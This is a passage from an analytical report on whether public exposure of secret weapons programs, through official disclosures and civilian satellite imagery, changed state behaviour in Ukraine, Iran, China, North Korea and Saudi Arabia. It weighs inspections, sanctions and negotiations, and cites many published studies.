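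American forecasts would not have changed Putin's mind, because US officials also thought that Kyiv could fall quickly, and some of them said so to journalists. They had intercepted messages in which Russian officials worried that an invasion would bring greater losses than Putin realized, but he relied on a small circle of people, few of whom contradicted him. The disclosures showed him that Washington knew his plan but gave him little reason to think it would fail. Satellite images could not give him that reason either, because they are much better for counting tanks than for judging how well an army will fight.

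Gurantz (2024), in *Pretexts for War and the Preinvasion Crisis in Ukraine*, argues that American military restraint helped make Russia look like the aggressor, but acknowledges that such restraint can weaken deterrence and leave an ally vulnerable. Moving more forces toward Ukraine might have helped deter an attack, but it would also have supported Russia's claim that NATO was threatening it.

Publicity may even have made it harder for Putin to back down. Six days before the invasion, The Moscow Times (2022) quoted an expert who warned that the more Washington revealed, the fewer ways Putin had to retreat without losing face. But Putin could easily have said that the exercises were over, as Shoigu had in April 2021, and mocked the Americans for a false alarm.

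### Did publicity delay the attack or spoil its pretexts?

The claim that publicity delayed the invasion rests mainly on dates that passed without an attack. Officials had thought an invasion likely on 20 January, and Biden told allies that it could come on 16 February. The warnings may have caused Russia to postpone, but the predicted dates may also have been wrong. Russia was still moving troops and supplies in January, and Putin had a diplomatic reason to wait for the Beijing Winter Olympics to end on 20 February. Estonia's foreign intelligence service had calculated that Russian forces would be ready for a full-scale attack from the second half of February. They attacked in that period, so there was little delay for publicity to explain. Even Huminski, who thinks the campaign did much good, says only that it perhaps stalled parts of the Kremlin's plans.

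The case that the disclosures spoiled Russia's pretexts is stronger. Nilsson argues that they forced Russia to invade without the cover of fabricated incidents, and Gurantz reaches a similar conclusion but admits that the effect is hard to measure. Announcing in advance that Russia plans to stage an atrocity makes audiences suspicious of any atrocity Russia reports. This could work even if Russia carries out the plan. A person familiar with the campaign told Stars and Stripes that the aim was to create such skepticism.

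It is unclear whether Russia canceled any staged incident. Harrington noted that if the predicted fake video never appeared, nobody could tell whether the warning had stopped it or had been wrong. Huminski adds that Russia may not have needed a pretext that Westerners would believe. Russia did give its own public other justifications, including false claims that Ukraine was committing genocide against Russian speakers. Losing a staged incident made the war harder to defend abroad but did not prevent it. Almost all the credit for this effect belongs to official disclosure, because civilian analysts could not see a secret operation being planned.

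### Allied unity, sanctions and arms

Western officials claim more success in uniting their allies than in deterring Russia. Avril Haines, the US director of national intelligence, told senators that intelligence helped galvanize the response, and Burns said that its credibility strengthened the alliance. In *Intelligence and the War in Ukraine*, Riemer (2022) also concludes that the disclosures helped build a united front but failed to deter Russia.

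French and German intelligence remained unconvinced for months that Russia would invade, and allies' intelligence persuaded the French only on the evening before the attack. The disclosures therefore did not create a shared belief in the invasion before it happened. Once Russian columns were driving toward Kyiv, it was obvious who had attacked, and many governments would probably have imposed heavy sanctions even without the disclosures.

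Preparation is the more plausible benefit. Gustafson and colleagues write that early warning streamlined the legal case for sanctions and for sending lethal aid. In London, it strengthened the argument for giving Ukraine NLAWs, portable anti-tank missiles that proved important in the first weeks of the war. It could speed up these decisions even though many allies still doubted that Russia would invade.

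But much of that warning was given privately. Biden pushed to share information with allied governments so that they would start planning, and Washington spent months declassifying it. Ministers could act on these briefings without publicity. Public releases helped them explain their decisions to voters, and images from civilian sources gave skeptics something to check, but the available evidence doesn't show how much either sped up sanctions or arms deliveries.

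Publicity also harmed Ukraine. In January Zelensky asked Biden to "calm down the messaging" because talk of war was causing panic in the markets. Estimates put the economic damage at more than $15 billion. He also feared that people would flee before the fighting began. Russia could cause some of this harm just by keeping troops near the border, and each new report of an imminent invasion added to it.

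## Natanz, China's silo fields and the role of inspections

Uranium plants and missile bases take years to build, so exposure has more time to influence a state's decisions than it had on the Ukrainian border. In December 2002, civilian analysts published satellite images of two secret nuclear sites in Iran. In the summer of 2021, others found about 250 missile silos under construction in northern China. Iran let inspectors in two months after the images appeared and agreed in October 2003 to suspend uranium enrichment, while China went on building. One large difference is that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, could demand answers from Iran, while nobody had the right to demand them from China.

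### How Natanz and Arak became public

On 14 August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, told reporters in Washington about secret nuclear sites near Natanz and Arak. It claimed that Iran had disguised Natanz as an anti-desertification project and ran it through a front company, Kalaye Electric, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Iran Nuclear Update 2003* (2003). The group correctly located the Natanz site but mistakenly described it as a plant for making reactor fuel.

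The Institute for Science and International Security, a private research group in Washington, used the exiles' information to find both sites and buy satellite images of them. It published its findings on 12 December, and CNN broadcast the pictures. The institute identified Arak as a plant for heavy water, which some reactors need and which can help a country produce plutonium for bombs. None of Iran's known reactors could justify such a plant, so the institute suspected that Iran was planning another reactor. The buildings at Natanz looked unsuitable for making fuel and more like a hall for gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to enrich it for use in reactors or, at higher concentrations, in bombs. The institute relied on confidential sources as well as the images to reach this conclusion.

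The US government already knew about Natanz, according to *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006), a post by Jeffrey Lewis on the blog Arms Control Wonk that draws on reporting in a nuclear trade newsletter. American agencies had suspected an enrichment plant there for about a year, based on spy satellite images and procurement records. In mid-2002, before the exiles spoke, the US government gave the coordinates of both sites to the IAEA, whose staff began studying commercial images of them. The exiles' information may also have come from a government. Lewis thinks somebody leaked the American findings to them, while the Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran* reports a widespread belief that Israeli intelligence supplied the evidence.

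Still, one of the civilian analysts, Corey Hinderstein, was the first person to publicly identify Natanz as a centrifuge plant, as Lewis (2007) points out in *NCRI Still Didn't Discover Natanz*. American officials also began to speak more openly. In August a State Department spokesman had declined to discuss the exiles' claims because they involved intelligence matters, the Arms Control Association reported. The day after CNN showed the images, his colleague Richard Boucher said that Iran had been "caught constructing a secret underground site," according to the Acronym Institute's *US Alleges Clandestine Nuclear Activity in Iran*.

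This fits the common knowledge view, but Washington was already moving in that direction. It had briefed other nuclear supplier countries about Natanz in October.

### The questions Iran had to answer

Iran had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons, promising not to build any and accepting IAEA safeguards, a system of declarations and inspections that covers all of a country's nuclear material. Building Natanz in secret did not clearly violate those safeguards, because Iran's agreement required it to open a new plant to inspectors only six months before bringing in nuclear material. Many other governments had agreed in the 1990s to report new plants before starting construction, but Iran had refused.

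Iran told the IAEA about Natanz in September 2002, a month after the exiles' press conference and three months before the civilian images appeared. The agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, wanted to see the site, but Iran postponed his visit and then canceled it the same week the institute published the images. By then the parties already expected him to go in February 2003, and he did. The images therefore did not bring the visit forward, although they may have made it harder for Iran to postpone it again.

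ElBaradei found a pilot plant that was "nearly ready for operation" and a much larger one under construction. Iran planned to install more than 50,000 centrifuges in the larger plant, starting in early 2005. Analysts could measure the halls from satellite images but could not assess the centrifuges inside. After the visit, Albright and Hinderstein (2003) reported in *The Iranian Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plant at Natanz* that the IAEA considered the centrifuges sophisticated and the product of a large, expensive effort.

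That discovery raised the question of whether Iran had tested centrifuges with uranium. Engineers would normally do so, and Iran would have had to declare any uranium it used. Iran denied doing such tests. Inspectors asked to take samples at Kalaye Electric, the company the exiles had named, and Iran kept them waiting for months. The samples contained particles of enriched uranium, and in October 2003 Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with undeclared uranium gas. Those tests clearly broke the safeguards agreement, though the construction at Natanz may not have.

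Exposing Natanz was useful because it gave the IAEA a specific question that Iran was obliged to answer. Inspectors could then check the answer, and giving a false one was a further offense. The images did not prove a violation, but they helped draw attention to a program in which inspectors found several.

Iran might have declared Natanz soon anyway. The pilot plant was almost finished in February 2003, so under the six-month rule a declaration was due around then. If Iran meant to obey the rule, publicity revealed the plant only a few months early. Boucher believed Iran had never intended to declare it, and the secret tests at Kalaye make his suspicion more plausible.

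### Pressure or fear of invasion?

In September 2003 the IAEA's board called on Iran to suspend enrichment and gave it until the end of October to answer the agency's questions. On 21 October Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment, cooperate with the agency and accept stricter inspections.

Iran may also have made this concession because it feared an invasion. American troops had taken Baghdad in April, in a war that Washington justified by citing banned weapons, and Iran's leaders had grounds to fear that they were next. This fear would also help explain why Iran resumed enrichment work in January 2006, when the war in Iraq was tying down American forces.

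The timing and terms of the agreement point to the inspections, however. Iran conceded six months after the fall of Baghdad but ten days before the board's deadline, and its concessions closely matched the board's demands. In 2007 the American intelligence agencies judged that Iran had suspended enrichment and halted secret work on weapons mainly because of international scrutiny and pressure after its undeclared activities were exposed. The Bush administration had little reason to welcome that conclusion, and Common Dreams' *US Intelligence Review Directly Contradicts Bush's Line On Iran* (2007) reports that the agencies had rewritten the estimate three times under pressure from Vice President Dick Cheney. But "pressure" on Iran could include the threat of an attack, so the estimate does not rule out fear of invasion as a cause.

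The two explanations work better together than alone. In terms of the cost condition, inspections raised the chance that others would discover Iran's violations (*p*), and the army next door raised the possible punishment (*C*). Inspectors' findings also gave the Europeans something definite to ask for. Without the army, Iran might have delayed longer, as it had with ElBaradei's visit.

Iran also gave up fairly little in this concession. It did not have to dismantle anything, and its large plant was not due to receive centrifuges for more than a year. Iran also kept building during the suspension. The Los Angeles Times' *Satellite Photo Shows Activity at Iran Nuclear Plant* describes a 2 January 2006 image of seven buildings under construction at Natanz, all of which had appeared in the previous year.

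### What Iran did next

Iranian technicians removed the IAEA's seals at Natanz in January 2006. The next month the agency's board voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council, which imposed its first sanctions on the country that December. The sanctions came more than four years after the exiles' press conference, and the case against Iran rested mostly on what inspectors had found. Iran continued to enrich uranium under the sanctions.

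Iran also secretly built another enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. It told the IAEA about the plant on 21 September 2009, and Western governments announced it four days later. A senior American official said Iran had confessed only because it knew that US intelligence had found the site. Common Dreams (2009) disputes this, noting that American intelligence did not know why Iran had come forward. It suggests that Iran kept quiet while it feared an air attack and told the agency once the danger seemed lower. Either way, the exposure of Natanz had not persuaded Iran to declare its next plant early.

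Under a 2015 agreement with the United States and other powers, Iran accepted new limits on uranium enrichment in return for relief from sanctions, and the IAEA monitored Iran's compliance. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran later exceeded the limits.

In June 2025 the United States bombed Natanz, Fordow and a complex at Esfahan. All three were declared sites under IAEA safeguards, according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*, so the attackers did not need civilian analysts to find them. Civilian images became more important afterward, when Iran kept inspectors away from the bombed sites. Analysts could still follow work at Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site near Natanz that the June strikes did not hit.

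These images could not show what Iran was doing underground. When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in 2026, President Trump said Iran was trying to rebuild its nuclear program. The Arms Control Association agreed that activity at Pickaxe had continued and that the site could become dangerous once operating. But it found that neither Trump nor Israel's prime minister had presented evidence of work on a weapon, and the IAEA's director general said his agency saw no "structured program" to make one. An image of a tunnel entrance is consistent with either side's account because it cannot show whether there are centrifuges inside. Years of published images had not stopped the digging at Pickaxe. Once the war began, commercial images of the region became harder to obtain.

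### How analysts found China's silos

For decades China had only about 20 silos, or underground launch tubes, for its intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Then Decker Eveleth, an intern at the Middlebury Institute, spent weeks searching satellite images of China's deserts and found about 120 more under construction near Yumen, in Gansu province. The *Washington Post* published the discovery on 30 June 2021.

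No image showed a missile. Lewis and Eveleth (2021), in *Chinese ICBM Silos*, describe how they reached their conclusion from several clues:

- Large shelters covered the construction sites. Identical shelters stood at Jilantai, a missile training area where parts of silos lay in the open beside them.
- Some earlier images showed a round pit before the shelter went up over it.
- Each shelter stood about 3 km from its nearest neighbor, in a regular pattern that resembled an old American plan for missile bases.
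- Trenches, probably for communications cables, ran from what looked like underground launch control centers, each connected to ten of the sites.

Any one of these clues might have had another explanation, but a factory or a wind farm would be unlikely to produce them all. Lewis and Eveleth first told reporters that construction had begun after February 2021, then corrected themselves when they found in older images that it had started in March 2020.

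The discovery depended more on frequent, wide coverage than on sharp images. The analysts estimated that the site covered roughly 700 square miles. A typical high-resolution image covers about 30, so they would have needed more than 20 images to see it all, and a reason to order them. The American company Planet photographed the whole area almost daily at a resolution of 3 meters, which is too coarse to show much detail but good enough to spot a large shelter in an empty desert.

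Once analysts knew the pattern, they could look for it elsewhere. Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research group in Washington, found the second field. An institute run by the US Air Force published the third, so one of the three discoveries came from within government. *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* (Bugos and Masterson, 2021) gives the early counts, and *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) gives the later ones.

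| Field | Publication | First count | Count in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yumen, Gansu | 30 June 2021, Middlebury | 119 | 120 |
| Hami, Xinjiang | 26 July 2021, FAS | 110 | 110 |
| Yulin (near Hanggin Banner), Inner Mongolia | 12 August 2021, US Air Force institute | at least 29 | 90 |

The three fields contain 320 silos. China is also building 30 silos for an older type of missile in mountains farther south and east. The 350 new silos outnumber the silo-based ICBMs Russia operates.

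### Reactions in Beijing and Washington

China neither confirmed nor denied the discovery. On 30 July 2021 its foreign ministry told the Associated Press that it was not aware of the situation at Hami, and the state-run *Global Times* condemned the Yumen report. An official Chinese paper on arms control in November 2025 did not acknowledge the buildup. It repeated that China keeps its nuclear forces "at the minimum level required for national security," as Liang (2026) notes in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*.

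American officials were much more vocal. Admiral Charles Richard, the head of US Strategic Command, called the expansion a "strategic breakout" and said that even "breathtaking" might not be a strong enough word for it. According to The Cipher Brief, he also encouraged the civilian analysts, asking, "can I suggest you keep looking?" Republicans in Congress cited the silos as a reason to modernize US nuclear weapons faster. The State Department invited Beijing to talk about reducing the risks of an arms race.

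The analysts' findings were useful to American officials partly because they supported what those officials had been saying. In 2019 the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency had predicted that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade, and Pentagon reports from 2018 to 2020 had said that China seemed to be considering silos for its newest ICBM. The images gave visible evidence for these warnings. But in November 2021 the Pentagon published a forecast of up to 1,000 Chinese warheads by 2030, so the buildup would probably have become a political issue in Washington that year even without Eveleth's work.

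The invitation to talk achieved little. China had already refused in 2020 to join arms control talks with the United States and Russia. It held a round of consultations with the United States in November 2023, but the Pentagon reported two years later that China still had "no appetite" for more comprehensive discussions. China says the United States and Russia should cut their much larger arsenals first.

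### Construction and loading since 2021

Exposure did not stop the construction. Kristensen and colleagues found that work was continuing at all three fields in 2026 and that the fields might be years from full operation. Since early 2025, crews had been digging tunnels beside what is probably the Yumen headquarters. In May, Reuters journalists Torode, Chen and Kawoosa (2026) reported in *China is building launch pads near its nuclear missile silos* that they had identified more than 80 previously unreported concrete launch pads near Hami, some apparently suited to mobile missiles. Asia Times describes the pads as part of an effort to help China's missiles survive an attack.

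It is harder to tell how many silos hold missiles. In December 2024 the Pentagon said China had loaded at least some of them, and a year later it put the number at more than 100. Civilian analysts could not confirm this. Korda (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* that his team had not found enough evidence, and by July they had checked images from several companies without seeing widespread loading. The Pentagon may have relied on spies or intercepted messages, or crews may have loaded the missiles when no commercial satellite was overhead.

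The number has nonetheless spread and grown. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) attribute the figure of more than 100 to the Pentagon. SIPRI's press release omits that attribution and says China had loaded "hundreds" of missiles. Even the FAS estimate of 620 Chinese warheads is not fully independent of the Pentagon's. Kristensen and colleagues could reproduce the Pentagon's total of more than 600 only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos.

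Commercial images from April and May 2024 showed covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen. The covers were too low for crews to load missiles beneath them. The FAS team linked them to American intelligence reports that corruption had left some silos with lids that did not open properly. If that is right, the covers were part of a repair and had nothing to do with foreign criticism.

### Why the same kind of evidence had different effects

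When Iran kept inspectors out of Kalaye Electric, the IAEA could report the delay to its board, and the board could set a deadline. China faced no such process over its silos. Its foreign ministry said it was not aware of them, and no inspector could ask to see them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes China as one of five nuclear powers and sets no ceiling on its arsenal, and no other treaty limited the silos.

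Five years of satellite images have not established whether a particular silo at Yumen holds a missile, a question that has divided the Pentagon and civilian analysts. The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces until it expired in February 2026, allowed each side to visit the other's missile bases and check how many warheads a selected missile carried. China never joined the treaty, but a similar visit to Yumen could establish in a day whether a selected silo held a missile.

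The two cases differed in more than inspection rights. China can veto any Security Council penalty, and its nuclear weapons make the threat of invasion much less credible. Even if the IAEA had found China in violation of a rule, the finding might have had no consequences. Inspection rights also depend on the state's cooperation. North Korea, which also enriches uranium, expelled the agency's inspectors in 2009.

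Even in Iran, inspections had limited power to compel the government. They established facts that satellites could not, and they helped produce a suspension of enrichment that lasted a little over two years. After that, Iran accepted sanctions rather than give up enrichment.

### Did China want the silos seen?

Beijing may not have regarded the exposure as a loss. A nuclear force deters attack only if other countries know about it. More than a hundred identical shelters in open desert are hard to hide, and China certainly knew that American spy satellites would see them. In the cost condition, *C* could even be negative, because publicity would make the program more valuable to China.

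One version of this idea is the shell game. In the late 1970s, the United States planned to build 4,600 shelters for 200 MX missiles and move the missiles among them, so that the Soviet Union would have to attack every shelter to be sure of destroying all the missiles. China studied the idea in the 1980s but instead built decoys, shallow holes that looked like real silos. Lewis strongly suspected that Yumen was a new shell game, while Eveleth was neutral. A shell game works only if an enemy can see the silos but doesn't know which ones are full. It would fit the evidence so far, but so would a plan to fill every silo gradually.

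China's behavior in 2021 gives less support to the idea that it wanted publicity. A government hoping to impress its rivals could have announced the silos, or at least confirmed them once newspapers had reported them. China may have been content for the Pentagon to see them but less happy about a public debate that strengthened the case for more American weapons.

China later became more open. At a parade in September 2025, it displayed a vehicle labeled DF-31BJ. The vehicle is probably a loader for the silos, since the "J" appears to stand for *jing*, Chinese for "well" and the army's term for a silo. A year later, China acknowledged for the first time what the desert silos held, according to *FOTO Nakon godina nagađanja Kina prvi put priznala što drži u silosima* (2026), a report in the Croatian newspaper Jutarnji list. By then China had spent five more years building them.

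## North Korea's undeclared bases and the 2018–19 summits

North Korea had no IAEA inspectors on its territory in 2018, but it was negotiating with the United States, which could refuse to lift sanctions because of what it learned. On 12 June 2018, President Trump and Kim Jong Un met in Singapore, where Kim committed to "complete denuclearization" in a short statement with almost no details. They met again in Hanoi, Vietnam, in February 2019 and left without an agreement. In the nine months before Hanoi, civilian analysts publicized a suspected uranium plant and more than a dozen missile bases, and some of them openly wanted to influence the terms of a deal.

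### The November 2018 study

Beyond Parallel, a CSIS research program on Korea, published *Undeclared North Korea* on 12 November 2018. Its researchers had located 13 of an estimated 20 missile operating bases that North Korea had never acknowledged. Joseph Bermudez, the lead author, had studied the country's missile forces since 1985 and relied on interviews with defectors and officials as well as satellite images. Much of the work was sorting through the more than 65 places that news reports and defectors had named as missile bases. Some sources had given several names to one base, and others had mistaken air defense or rocket sites for missile bases.

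A missile operating base houses a missile unit and its launch vehicles, usually in tunnels in a narrow mountain valley. In a war, the vehicles would drive out and fire from elsewhere, often from a wide spot in a road. The study profiled Sakkanmol, a base about 50 miles north of the border with South Korea. Its seven tunnels had room for up to 18 vehicles. The base held short-range missiles, and the researchers had seen only minor changes there since Kim took power in 2011.

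### What "undeclared" meant

No agreement required North Korea to list its bases, although the word "undeclared" suggests that it had left them off a required list. American negotiators had asked for a list, and North Korean officials had answered that it would amount to a "target list." Beyond Parallel wrote only that North Korea would "presumably" have to declare the bases in a final deal.

The *New York Times* went further, accusing the North of offering to dismantle one major launch site while improving more than a dozen others. Its story, which Pulse Nigeria carries in full as *In North Korea, missile bases suggest a great deception* (2018), also acknowledged that US intelligence agencies had long known about the bases. Trump tweeted the next day that the story contained "nothing new" and called it fake news. South Korea's presidential spokesman said that intelligence agencies had been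 watching the sites in much more detail with military satellites, and that the North "never promised to dismantle these missile bases" (Lee, 2018, *Secret missile sites?*).

Several specialists also rejected the headline. Jeffrey Lewis told the *Washington Post*'s Adam Taylor (2018) that Kim "hasn't broken any promises." Leon Sigal, a specialist on negotiations with North Korea, pointed out in 38 North's *The New York Times' Misleading Story on North Korean Missiles* (2018) that the United States and North Korea had no agreement limiting missile deployments. Klingner agreed in *North Korean Missile Bases are a Violation, but Not a "Deception"* (2018) but added that UN resolutions required the North to abandon its missile program altogether. Beyond Parallel later counted ten such resolutions in its study of another base, Sangnam-ni.

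Klingner's distinction is sound, but it shows why the exposure led to no new penalty. The missile program violated the resolutions whether or not anyone could find the bases, and the Security Council had already imposed sanctions for it. The study was more awkward for Trump, who had said after Singapore that North Korea was no longer a nuclear threat. Tong Kim (2018) observed in *Energized debate on N. Korea* that the report had drawn hawkish comments from both American parties even though it contained no important new information. Some critics said the North Koreans had fooled Trump.

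### How analysts found Kangson

The suspected uranium plant became public in stages, starting with information from governments. David Albright, whose institute had published the Natanz images in 2002, wrote in *On the Question of Another North Korean Centrifuge Plant* (May 2018) that North Korea might have a secret enrichment site called Kangsong. Officials had told him about the site and attributed the information to a defector, but he did not know its location. A few weeks later, the *Washington Post* reported the name as "Kangson."

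Lewis's team at the Middlebury Institute worked out that Kangson was the Japanese colonial-era name for Chollima, a town near Pyongyang. They searched the area and eliminated other large buildings until they had a candidate. The Diplomat's *Revealing Kangson, North Korea's First Covert Uranium Enrichment Site* (2018) describes their evidence:

- A wall about a kilometer long surrounded the site, which included a main hall and what looked like staff housing.
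- In eight winter images, snow covered the surrounding roofs but not the roof of the main hall, so something inside was producing heat.
- North Korean propaganda showed the country's leaders visiting every other large facility nearby, but not this one.

Lewis said his team could not tell whether the building was an enrichment plant. An American official confirmed to The Diplomat that it was the site US intelligence called Kangson. American agencies had noticed the construction in 2007 and had suspected a nuclear purpose since 2010.

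Doubts that Kangson was a uranium enrichment plant lasted for years. In August 2018 the IAEA said only that the site's features were "not inconsistent" with enrichment. 38 North's *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2020) argues that the site lacked the usual supporting infrastructure and more likely made centrifuge parts. In September 2024, North Korean state media published photographs of Kim touring a hall full of centrifuges. Analysts matched the hall to Kangson, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *North Korea appears to confirm existence of second uranium enrichment plant* (2024). The 2018 identification was therefore probably right, but nobody could have shown that from public evidence alone at the time of the Hanoi summit.

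### What Trump said in Hanoi

After the summit, Trump told reporters that Kim had been willing to give up Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear complex, but wanted all sanctions lifted in return. According to the American Presidency Project's transcript, *The President's News Conference in Hanoi, Vietnam* (2019), Trump told David Sanger, who had co-written the "great deception" story, that he needed more because there were other things "that you haven't written about, that we found." Asked whether this included a second enrichment plant, Trump replied "Exactly" and added that he thought the North Koreans "were surprised that we knew."

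It is unclear which plant Trump meant. Kangson is the obvious candidate, and Daum's *IAEA suspects Kangson facility of enriched uranium production* (2020) calls it the immediate cause of the breakdown, but journalists had already been writing about Kangson for nine months. According to The Washington Times (2019), a South Korean newspaper reported a week later that Trump had meant Bungang, a previously undisclosed site near Yongbyon.

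The American demand probably came from secret intelligence, whether Trump meant Bungang or Kangson. Analysts had not yet exposed Bungang, and his government had suspected Kangson for about eight years before analysts exposed it. Public analysis had more influence on the press conference, because it enabled a reporter to ask about a second plant. Trump's answer then officially confirmed what had been a suspicion. The US Institute of Peace (USIP, 2019) noted that specialists mostly knew about such sites already, but that the confirmation was new.

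A dispute in 2026 showed how much official confirmation can matter. In March, South Korea's unification minister, Chung Dong-young, told parliament that the North also had an enrichment plant at Kusong. Albright's institute had suggested in 2016 that an aircraft factory there might once have held up to 300 centrifuges. Washington nevertheless accused Chung of leaking American secrets and suspended some intelligence sharing with Seoul, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea's Kusong comes into spotlight* (2026). Researchers had discussed Kusong for a decade without such a reaction. Chung's ministry replied that he had used public sources, including a CSIS report, but Victor Cha of CSIS said that report was about explosives tests, not enrichment.

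### Effects on the negotiation

Exposure could have added to American demands, made a partial deal harder for Trump to defend, or made Pyongyang less willing to compromise.

There is little sign that public exposure added demands to the negotiations. Four weeks before the Hanoi summit, the American envoy Stephen Biegun said that Kim had promised to dismantle all his plutonium and enrichment facilities, including those beyond Yongbyon (The Japan Times, 2019). By Biegun's account, Kim made this promise to Secretary of State Mike Pompeo in October 2018, a month before the CSIS study appeared. Pyongyang had never stated it publicly. Albright's announcement did come before October, but in *Revisiting Kangsong* (October 2018) he writes that officials had already told him that more than half of the North's known nuclear sites were outside Yongbyon, so they could see the problem with a deal limited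 to that complex without his announcement.

Exposing the missile bases had even less effect on American demands. Pompeo complained in Hanoi that closing Yongbyon would leave the North's missiles and warheads in place, but eliminating the missiles was already American policy before the study. According to Beyond Parallel's running list, the bases have never been part of any negotiation with the United States.

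There is better evidence that exposure made a partial deal politically harder to accept, and it comes from Trump himself. He said in Hanoi that he had papers ready to sign, but that reporters would have called it a "terrible deal" if he had. He told Sanger that "you and others would've said we didn't get enough." Analysts had been trying to create this kind of pressure. Cha told the *New York Times* in November that people feared Trump would accept "a bad deal" in exchange for a test site and a few other concessions. Albright had published partly to argue that a deal covering only Yongbyon had little value.

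But Trump may have been giving a flattering explanation for a failed summit. He had dismissed the CSIS findings in November without changing his plans, and leaked intelligence reports had already given his critics similar arguments. Kim's demand for sanctions relief could have ended the talks even if Trump had not feared bad press. The remarks show that Trump expected criticism, but they don't show that he would have signed without it.

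If the pressure did help prevent a deal, it may also have prevented a large cut in North Korea's capacity to make nuclear material. Lewis and Lair (2025), in *A New Enrichment Plant at Yongbyon*, estimate that the halls operating at Yongbyon in 2019 could make about 86 kg of highly enriched uranium a year and Kangson about 73 kg, so closing Yongbyon would have removed roughly 54% of their combined capacity. It would also have shut the country's only known source of plutonium. In 2018, American intelligence put Kangson's output at twice Yongbyon's, which would mean that closing Yongbyon removed only a third. Neither calculation includes any other secret plant. The Arms Control Association judged that a verified shutdown of Yongbyon in return for limited sanctions relief would have been a significant step, but that lifting all the sanctions would have given away too much leverage.

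Nothing indicates that exposure hardened Pyongyang's position. It had already canceled a meeting with Pompeo planned for 8 November when the CSIS study came out, and the second summit still took place. Ankit Panda, who broke the Kangson story in The Diplomat, suggested that the North might be less willing to hide the plant once it was public, but that did not happen in Hanoi. Trump later said that Kim had offered one or two of five sites, and North Korea did not publish photographs of the centrifuges until 2024, when it was showing off its arsenal and no longer bargaining over it.

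### The bases since 2018

In the two parts of *Changes at North Korean Missile Operating Bases* (2024), Beyond Parallel revisited several of the bases and found them still in use and in the same places.

| Base | Missiles it probably houses | Changes visible by 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sakkanmol | Short-range | New headquarters building and greenhouses; tunnel entrances unchanged |
| Sino-ri | Medium-range | More than 20 new housing units |
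| Sangnam-ni | Intermediate-range | A rebuilt warehouse and what looks like a swimming pool |
| Yusang-ni | Possibly intercontinental | Most surface construction finished in 2019; few changes since |
| Kal-gol | Short- or medium-range | Continued development; launch pads for training crews |

Better housing and food are investments in bases that North Korea intends to keep, although these improvements do not add missiles. Beyond Parallel links them to Kim's efforts to raise the missile force's readiness and morale. It has not reported that any base it has profiled has closed or moved, although its estimate of 15 to 20 bases includes some that may be abandoned.

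Analysts have also found more bases, but North Korea has not necessarily built more. By 2025 Beyond Parallel had located 15. That August it published the first detailed public study of Sinpung-dong, a base that is 27 km from the Chinese border and probably holds six to nine intercontinental missiles. North Korea had built most of it between 2004 and 2014, so it was already operating while Trump and Kim were negotiating. Trees planted over the tunnel entrances now make them hard to see except in winter.

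Radio Free Asia's *North Korean buildings near DMZ could be rocket infrastructure, experts say* (2026) describes 21 recently built structures near the South Korean border, probably shelters for launch vehicles. Lewis and Lair estimate that new halls at Yongbyon and Kangson raised North Korea's known uranium production capacity from about 159 kg a year in 2019 to 232 kg by 2025, with another plant under construction.

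Since Trump returned to office in 2025, North Korea has repeatedly demanded recognition as a nuclear power before it will resume talks, according to WNYC's *As Trump courts Kim, Pyongyang ups the price* (2026). In December 2026, satellite images showed work on a large new building next to Yongbyon's main reactor. *North Korea starts large new construction project at Yongbyon nuclear complex* (Zwirko, 2026) connects the construction to Kim's call for more nuclear material.

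## Saudi missile and uranium sites and pressure from the US Congress

Saudi Arabia is one of the biggest buyers of American weapons and also wants American nuclear reactors, so public exposure can influence its behavior indirectly. After analysts reveal a secret program, members of Congress can object, and the US government can withhold something the Saudis want until they change course.

Each uncertain step between exposure and punishment lowers the expected penalty. Suppose a missile program is worth 10 to Saudi Arabia and American cooperation is worth 30. Exposure has a one-in-two chance of leading Congress to vote to withhold that cooperation, and such a vote has a one-in-four chance of surviving a presidential veto and any loopholes. The expected penalty is then 3.75 (30 × 0.5 × 0.25), which is less than 10, so the Saudis would go ahead, even though they would never give up American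 cooperation for the program if the loss were certain.

### The missile factory near al-Dawadmi

In January 2019 the *Washington Post* reported that Jeffrey Lewis's team at the Middlebury Institute had found what looked like a ballistic missile factory at a base near al-Dawadmi, about 145 miles west of Riyadh. According to Global News, *Jane's Defence Weekly* had identified the base in 2013, but the factory was a new discovery. NDTV reported that two other missile experts checked the images for the *Post* and agreed that they appeared to show a plant for making and testing rocket engines, probably with solid fuel. Chin (2019) notes in *Satellite Imagery Suggests Saudi Arabia Is Building Ballistic Missile Factory* that one of them, Michael Elleman, thought it closely resembled a missile plant in Lantian, China. The images did not show whether the plant was making missiles yet.

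US intelligence agencies knew more. In June CNN (2019) cited three sources who said Saudi Arabia had expanded its missile program through recent purchases from China. The Senate Intelligence Committee had access to this intelligence, but the Trump administration had not told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Democratic staff on that committee found out on their own, in one case from a foreign official during an unrelated trip to the Middle East. Robert Menendez, the committee's senior Democrat, called the omission "egregious." Its Republican chairman, Jim Risch, said it was an accident, because the agencies collect more than senators can see.

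The intelligence agencies therefore learned little from the images, but most of Congress had not known what they showed. It is unclear whether the images prompted the committee's staff to start asking questions, so the classified briefing that Menendez obtained on 9 April might have happened anyway. CNN's sources said the briefing went far beyond what the *Post* had published.

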